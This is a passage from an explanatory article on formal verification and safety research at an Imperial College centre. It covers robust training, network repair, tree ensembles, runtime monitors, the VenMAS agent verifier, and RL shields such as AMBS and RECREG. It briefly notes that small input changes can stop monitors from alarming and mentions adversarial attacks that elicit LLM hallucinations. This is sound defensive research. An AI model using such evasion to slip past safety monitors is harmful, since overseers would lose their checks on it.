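The leading earlier method computed part of this bound with plain intervals, which treat pixels as independent even when a bias field brightens them all together. Henriksen and Lomuscio proved that, for a uniform change in brightness, intervals give bounds as loose as if every pixel could change separately. Their method, RSIP-SSIP, instead carries formulas in the coefficients through the network, as VeriNet does with its inputs. This would take a lot of computation with thousands of pixels as inputs, but is manageable with 16 coefficients. The robust part of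 the loss adds up the bounds on how far each wrong class could outscore the right one, so an image that is already provably robust adds nothing.

Each cell in the table gives accuracy on unaltered test images, followed by the share of images proved robust. The MRI network sorts brain scans into four classes. The values of ε are almost certainly in hundredths, since a multiplier of 40 would make no sense.

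| Data | ε | Ordinary training | Interval method | RSIP-SSIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 82.9%, 65.7% | 78.1%, 77.8% | 81.6%, 81.3% |
| | 10 | 82.9%, 5.7% | 66.8%, 64.9% | 79.6%, 75.1% |
| | 40 | 82.9%, 0% | 46.3%, 35.2% | 76.6%, 62.9% |
| MRI | 1 | 97.8%, 97.7% | 98.2%, 98.1% | 97.6%, 97.5% |
| | 10 | 97.8%, 17.4% | 97.2%, 92.1% | 97.9%, 96.1% |
| | 40 | 97.8%, 0% | 87.4%, 44.3% | 97.4%, 96.6% |

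The two methods perform similarly for small disturbances, but RSIP-SSIP is far better for large ones. It lost almost no accuracy on the MRI network. Training with it took 253 to 273 seconds per pass through the CIFAR-10 data, compared with 30 for ordinary training and 97 to 137 for the interval method.

The networks given ordinary training may still be robust on some images, despite their zeros. Henriksen and Lomuscio checked robustness with the quick bounds they used in training, and a complete verifier might have proved more. Training against a bound also produces networks on which that bound works well, so some of the improvement probably comes from the networks being easier to verify.

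### Repairing known mistakes

Robust training needs the training data, which the people running a network may not have. If they find a few inputs that the network gets wrong, they can train it further on those inputs, but Banerjee (2024) notes in *Budgeted Gradient Descent* that this can make it worse on new data.

*Repairing misclassifications in neural networks using limited data* (Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2022) presents I-REPAIR, a tool that takes a trained network and a finite list of misclassified inputs, and does not need the training set. It uses gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the output, to make localised changes to the weights. These changes are meant to give the listed inputs the right answers while trying to leave the network's other answers alone.

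I-REPAIR reduced the loss of accuracy by up to 90% compared with other leading repair methods. For example, if another method's repair lowered accuracy by ten percentage points, a 90% reduction would make the loss one point. The 90% figure is a best case relative to other tools, so it does not limit how much accuracy a particular repair might lose.

Repairing a network on a list of inputs also doesn't guarantee that it handles similar inputs correctly, such as a slightly different version of an image on the list. The repair changes the network's weights, so any earlier proof no longer applies and the network has to be verified again.

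The repair paper's listed funders are the Royal Academy of Engineering and DARPA, the US defence research agency, so it counts as the Centre's work only because Henriksen is an author.

### Decision trees

Many systems that make predictions from tables of data use decision trees instead of neural networks. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether feature 3 is below 0.5, and ends at a leaf that holds a prediction. A tree ensemble combines many trees. XGBoost, a popular program for building ensembles, adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and sums their outputs.

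Trees can be fragile because their predictions jump at each threshold. Suppose that inputs of 0.40 and 0.49 should give 10, and inputs of 0.70 and 0.80 should give 20. A threshold of either 0.50 or 0.60 fits all four points perfectly. If the threshold is 0.50, adding 0.02 to the input 0.49 doubles the prediction. If it is 0.60, changing any of the four inputs by up to 0.05 leaves its prediction the same.

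Robust training should therefore prefer the second threshold. But an adversary can push each training point near a threshold to either side, so ten such points give 1,024 combinations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) observed in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* that a naive search for the best split takes exponential time, and developed an efficient approximation.

Most later work also dealt with classification. In *Learning Robust XGBoost Ensembles for Regression Tasks*, Sharma, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025) extended robust training to any task with a differentiable loss, including regression, where the model predicts a number. They derived a formula for an upper bound on the worst-case loss that takes constant time to compute, so XGBoost can use the bound to choose splits without becoming much slower.

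Sharma and colleagues tested the method on 19 regression datasets from a standard benchmark of tabular data. Against changes of up to 0.05, the new ensembles were up to 44% more robust than the best earlier method and 113% more robust than ordinary XGBoost. A regression model has no class that must stay the same, so the researchers adapted regression measures to capture robustness. The percentages are relative gains on those measures and can't be compared with the certified percentages for image classifiers.

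Proving that a trained ensemble is robust is a separate problem and can be very hard. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) addressed this by restricting which ensembles training can produce. A verifier can check the robustness of these ensembles in polynomial time when the adversary may change every feature by up to a fixed amount. Under other standard measures of the size of a change, the problem remains NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

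### Monitoring inputs that no proof covers

A car's camera will record scenes that no proof covers, and a complete verifier may be too slow to check each one as it arrives. Stoica's monitors, which flag unfamiliar inputs, have to be fast enough to run in real time. Stoica told I-X that an alarm could trigger a fail-safe in a car or refer an unusual hospital scan to a doctor.

Several kinds of monitor check the values inside the network. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, combine two of these methods. One fits a bell curve to a unit's usual values and checks whether the current value is typical. If a unit almost always outputs between 2 and 4 on familiar images but outputs 11 on a new input, that input is probably unlike the familiar images.

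Monitoring is weaker than a proof because unfamiliar inputs may not produce unusual values, and familiar ones may. Developers can measure a monitor's accuracy on test data, but it may later receive a kind of input they never tested.

Even a monitor that correctly detects unfamiliar inputs can be of little use. Lin, Kaur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* that an unfamiliar input need not lead to a safety violation, and propose monitoring safety directly. More seriously, a monitor that checks only for unfamiliarity may raise no alarm when a network makes a wrong prediction about an ordinary-looking image. Guerin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* for judging monitors by how well they catch wrong predictions.

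Monitors can also lack robustness, since a small change to an input might stop them from raising an alarm. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio study robust detection in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, a 2026 conference paper that STAI CDT lists. Smoothing usually means averaging a model's output over many slightly altered copies of the input, so that no single small change has much effect.

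### Choosing what to prove

Each new specification covers one more kind of disturbance. Separate proofs about rotation and bias fields do not cover a rotated scan with uneven brightness, because neither included that combination. Some changes are also hard to express as a formula, such as a different viewpoint or a partly hidden object. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (2023), listed in SAIL's *PhD Opportunities*, defines the allowed changes using a latent variable model, a learned model of how images vary. The relevance of the proof then depends on how accurate the learned model is.

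Language raises the same problem, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewriting the whole sentence can preserve it. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio use changes that preserve meaning in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, a 2026 paper listed on SAIL's *Atri Sharma* page. Such attacks can find failures but cannot prove that there are none.

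A specification can also be too strict. A 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9, so a digit classifier that gave the same answer at every angle would be wrong. Someone has to decide how far an image can turn before the right answer changes, and the verifier cannot check that decision.

Batten and colleagues define robustness as keeping the label that the network gave to the unaltered image, even if that label was wrong. A network that labels a cat as a dog at every allowed angle is robust by this definition, as is one that outputs "no tumour" for every scan.

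## Verifying agents that act over time

The proofs described so far concern one answer to one input. An agent acts repeatedly, and each action changes its next input. When a car steers slightly left, for example, its view of the road changes slightly, so a proof about its first decision does not cover its second.

Small risks also add up. A controller with a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, independent of the other steps, has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Similarly, any looseness in a verifier's bounds tends to grow, because the bounds on where an agent could be after one step become the inputs to the next.

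Each additional agent multiplies the number of possible situations. Ten agents with ten states each have 10<sup>10</sup> joint states, and eleven have 10<sup>11</sup>. Imperial College London's *An Abstraction-based Technique for Safe Reinforcement Learning (EPSRC NIA Project)* describes another difficulty for agents that are still learning: each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents keep changing their behaviour.

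### The tools the students inherited

SAIL's model checker MCMAS and its later tool VenMAS are the group's work, not the Centre's.

An MCMAS user describes each agent's possible states and actions and what it can observe. MCMAS then works out which joint states the system can reach and checks a formula about time, knowledge or strategy against them. In the logic of knowledge, a train knows that a tunnel is empty if the tunnel is empty in every reachable state that the train can't distinguish from the current one. A formula about strategy might require that two trains can avoid meeting whatever the signal box does.

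Imperial College London's *Software* lists extensions of MCMAS for systems that agents can join or leave, and for systems with an unlimited number of agents. The second kind of extension avoids the multiplication problem by proving a property for any number of identical agents at once. Kouvaros outlines this method, among others, in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*.

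MCMAS needs an agent whose rules someone can write down. VenMAS handles an agent whose decisions come from a ReLU network. A typical requirement is

$$AG^{10}\,(|h| > 100),$$

where h is the height difference in feet between two aircraft. A means "on every possible path" and G<sup>10</sup> means "at every step up to the tenth", so the formula requires the aircraft to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten steps.

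VenMAS turns the network and its environment into a mixed-integer program, using the same binary variables for ReLUs as Venus. It adds a set of variables for each time step and links each state to the next through the network's action and the environment's response. It then looks for a path that violates the property. If the program has no solution, no such path exists and the property holds.

The limit on the number of steps is essential because, without it, even a simple environment and network can imitate any computer program. Deciding whether the agent ever reaches some state is then as hard as deciding whether a program ever stops, which no algorithm can do in every case.

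SAIL tested VenMAS on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is near. The system consists of nine neural networks with 100 hidden units each. Pilots can follow an instruction with more or less acceleration. SAIL modelled this as three choices per second, which gives up to 59,049 paths over ten seconds.

In one counterexample, the aircraft starts 129 feet above the other, descending at 22.5 feet per second. The network advises a climb every second, and the pilot responds as gently as the model allows. After three seconds the aircraft has begun to climb, but the gap has shrunk to 97.7 feet. This breaks the requirement, but it is not a near miss because the aircraft are still 22 seconds from passing each other. At the slowest descent tested, 19.5 feet per second, VenMAS proved that the aircraft stayed out of the 100-foot zone for all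 ten seconds. That proof covers only the three accelerations in the model, and a real pilot could choose one in between.

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues extended the approach to formulas about strategy and to systems of several agents that perceive their environment using neural networks but choose actions by ordinary programmed rules. More recently, *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) presented a framework for verifying neural agents with memory. It accepts any formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard language for properties of a single path, including formulas with no limit on the number of steps. The general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. None of the Centre's students in the table is an author.

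### Shielding an agent while it learns

Goodall works on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The policy changes throughout training, so a proof about one version may not hold for the next. A shield avoids this problem by checking each action just before the agent takes it, and replacing the action if it looks unsafe.

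The original shields computed the safe actions in advance from a known model of the environment. For many environments no such model exists. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore had the agent learn the model as well. Their method, AMBS, only needs someone to label which states are unsafe. In exchange, they gave up the strict guarantees of the original shields for a probabilistic requirement:

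$$\Pr(\text{no violation in the next } n \text{ steps}) \ \ge\ 1 - \Delta.$$

AMBS trains a task policy to collect reward and a separate safe policy to avoid violations. When the task policy proposes an action, the learned model simulates many futures in which the agent takes that action and then keeps following the task policy. The shield allows the action if the share of futures without a violation is at least 1 − Δ + ε, where the margin ε allows for error in the estimate. Otherwise, the safe policy chooses the action instead.

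In the experiments, Δ was 0.1 and ε was 0.09, so at least 99% of the simulated futures had to be safe. With 512 simulations, the shield allowed at most five violations. Each simulation ran for 15 steps, and a learned estimate of later risk extended the check to 30 steps.

How many simulations are enough? If the model were perfect, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, says that the estimate is within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ when the number of simulations m satisfies

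$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

For ε = 0.09 and 95% confidence, the formula requires 228 simulations. For a learned model, Goodall and Belardinelli leave half of ε for the model's own error, which quadruples the requirement to 911. They used 512, which by the same formula gives only about 75% confidence in each check.

Even that depends on the model being very accurate. The bound assumes that in every state, the model's probability for any set of next states is within ε/n of the truth, which is 0.003 over 30 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption "quite strong" and suggest that it may only need to hold in the states that matter for safety. They also give a formula for how much experience would be enough to meet it. For a grid with four actions and four possible next squares, the result is more than 11 million tries of each action from a square, at 95% confidence.

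The published proof also seems to understate how much model error can change the result. Suppose the real agent has a 0.3% chance of crashing at each step and the model misses this. The model is then within the permitted error, and every simulation looks safe, but the real chance of a crash within 30 steps is 8.6%. The proof assumes that model error can shift the result by at most 4.5 percentage points. Halving the error allowed at each step would fix this.

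The experiments used five Atari games, with the screen's pixels as input. The model was DreamerV3, an existing system that learns to predict what happens next. In Seaquest, for example, the rules are that a submarine must not be hit, run out of oxygen or surface without a rescued diver. The table gives the total violations during training, with the best score in brackets. The penalty method subtracts from the agent's reward when the agent breaks a rule.

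| Game | DreamerV3 alone | DreamerV3 with penalty | AMBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 (14,738) | 16,802 (19,832) | 12,638 (44,467) |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 (24) | 359,018 (24) | 66,248 (24) |
| Enduro | 167,933 (2,369) | 174,217 (2,365) | 132,147 (2,367) |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 (97,000) | 567,559 (97,200) | 10,936 (117,200) |
| Seaquest | 73,641 (4,860) | 64,679 (1,940) | 40,147 (145,550) |

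AMBS had the fewest violations of the three in every game, and in KungFuMaster it cut them by 97%. It also scored far higher in some games, probably because staying alive earns points there, so safer play also raises the score. But it still allowed thousands of violations, partly because it has to learn both the model and the safe policy from scratch. Two older methods with no shield did better than AMBS on Enduro. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

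### Later shields

In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli extended AMBS to continuous movement, using Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that also estimate how uncertain their predictions are.

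The most general version so far comes from Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*. AMBS checks a rule about one state at a time, such as "not out of oxygen". RECREG can also enforce rules that need memory, such as

$$\Box\,(\text{diver} \rightarrow \Diamond^{\le 30}\,\text{surface}),$$

which requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG turns the rule into a small automaton, in effect a counter with 31 states, and attaches the counter to the state of the game. The rule then becomes "never reach the counter's bad state", which ordinary methods can check.

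RECREG also tests the proposed action differently. AMBS simulates what happens if the task policy stays in control, whereas RECREG works out the risk if the backup policy takes over straight after that action. A car going fast towards a bend fails the AMBS test if its task policy would keep going fast, but it passes RECREG's if braking a second later would still be enough. RECREG should therefore make fewer unnecessary interventions.

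The permitted risk for a whole run has to be divided among its steps. If a run of 100 steps may fail with probability 1%, the simplest division allows 0.01% per step. Goodall and Belardinelli find this division too cautious in practice and instead keep a running budget, from which they subtract only the immediate risk of each step.

What RECREG guarantees depends on what is known in advance:

- If the environment's probabilities are known, the guarantee holds from the first step of training.
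- If the agent estimates the probabilities from experience, the guarantee holds with high confidence once it has tried every action in every state often enough. Halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the number of tries.
- If the agent learns the risk of each action directly, without a model, the proof covers only the behaviour that learning eventually settles on.

These results apply to environments small enough to list every state, and they assume that the danger of an unsafe action shows up within a fixed number of steps. Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with ProbShield, the method from their 2025 paper with Hamel-de le Court on probabilistic shielding, in four such environments with known probabilities. RECREG earned more reward in all four. Its measured safety was 95.1% in one environment that required 96%, and ProbShield's was 98.5% in another that required 99%. Both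 shortfalls are small enough to be sampling error.

RECREG again uses DreamerV3 for games played from pixels. On Seaquest, it obtained more reward than AMBS with a low violation rate, averaged over five runs, but its guarantee again depends on the accuracy of the learned model.

### "What if" questions

A shield checks what might happen next, but after an accident people also want to know whether a different decision would have prevented it. In a PhD project, Lally aims to express such questions in temporal logic so that a computer can check them (STAI CDT, *Jessica Lally*).

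The models here are Markov decision processes (MDPs), which list the states, the actions and the probability of each next state after each action. Ordinary temporal logic can express "the robot avoids a crash for ten steps with probability at least 0.95". Lally worked with Kazemi and Paoletti to develop PCFTL, a logic that adds cause and effect, as she explains in STAI CDT's *Advancing AI Safety* (2025). PCFTL can express what will happen if the robot switches to another policy, and what would have happened if it had switched earlier. It can also express the causal effect of switching, which is the difference the switch makes to the probability of an outcome. If the robot avoids a crash with probability 0.90 under its current policy and 0.97 under a new one, the causal effect is 0.07.

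Questions about the past are harder because they concern one particular run, including the chance events in it. Suppose two treatments each cure half of all patients, and a patient who took treatment A was not cured. Treatment B would also have failed if the same patients respond to both treatments, but it would have worked if B cures exactly the patients that A does not. A trial would show a 50% cure rate for each treatment either way, so no amount of trial data can distinguish the two cases.

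Earlier methods chose one causal model and relied on its result. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti argue in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* that many models usually fit the same data, and they develop a method that does not rely on a single one. For the patient above, the data allow any probability from 0 to 1. This range is not much help to a doctor, but it is less misleading than a precise number based on an assumption.

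*Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2025) addresses another limit, which is that evidence from one run may apply to only part of the environment. If a robot slipped in one corridor, that run is informative about other ways of crossing the same corridor, but it may provide no information about a corridor the robot never entered. The paper identifies which parts of the environment an observation is informative about and searches for a better policy only within those parts. This restriction can rule out the best policy, but in the experiments the search could still find optimal or nearly optimal policies.

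### Several agents learning together

Adalat's work brings shielding to groups. Adalat is one of the Centre's aligned students, according to Imperial College London's *Omar Adalat*.

In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) start from the problem of two robots at a narrow doorway, each of which can wait or go. It is unsafe only if both go, and the team does best if the first goes while the second waits. A central shield that controls both robots can allow this. But if each robot has its own shield, which allows only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, both robots have to wait forever.

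Their solution is a contract containing one promise for each agent. If the second robot promises always to wait, the first robot's shield can let the first robot go. The promises are temporal-logic formulas, so they can also describe behaviour that changes over time.

Each agent's safety may depend on the others keeping their promises, which could make the safety argument circular. Earlier work by Brorholt and colleagues avoided this by putting the agents in order and letting each one rely only on those before it. Adalat and colleagues instead check the whole contract at once. They turn each promise into an automaton, combine the automata with a model of the environment, and look for a set of permitted actions for each agent such that no combination of them can break a promise. Each agent can then choose from its own set without central control.

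This happens before training. During training, the agents try different contracts from the approved collection and come to favour those that earn the team more reward. A bad choice reduces the reward but not safety, since every approved contract is safe.

The guarantee is stronger than that of AMBS because it rules out violations altogether, but it needs an accurate finite model of the environment. The approach preserves the team's best safe behaviour only if the collection includes a contract that permits that behaviour. Adalat and colleagues evaluated the approach in six environments with 15 variants of the algorithms.

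Aamal Hussain, who completed a PhD in Belardinelli's group in 2024, studied whether agents that learn together eventually reach stable behaviour. In Q-learning, an agent keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. Two agents playing rock-paper-scissors could keep changing strategies forever, since each change by one gives the other a reason to change. FMAI Lab describes Hussain's topic as the long-run convergence and performance of such learning. A convergence proof covers the learning process, not the finished system, so the behaviour the agents settle on could still be unsafe.

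The Centre also advertised a project, *Verification of autonomous agents in uncertain environments*, on groups of agents that combine neural networks with known rules, such as the laws of motion. The project description calls the multi-agent case "a largely unexplored research area", with a few exceptions, and proposes testing the methods on autonomous wheelchairs in crowded places. It is unclear whether a student took up the project, although the 2025 framework by Hosseini and colleagues partly overlaps with it. It is also unclear whether anyone took up a King's project on verifying programs in Golog, a logic-based language for controlling robots and other agents.

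### Multimodal agents

SAIL has since moved towards much larger systems. Lomuscio says the lab's work on "multimodal and agentic AI" began in 2025. This work covers vision-language models, which process images and text together, and vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements.

Lomuscio's overview sets out this direction but gives no results for it. Vision-language-action models often have billions of parameters, while the nine VerticalCAS networks have only 900 hidden units in total. An instruction such as "put the cup somewhere safe" is also much harder to write as a formula than a height difference of 100 feet.
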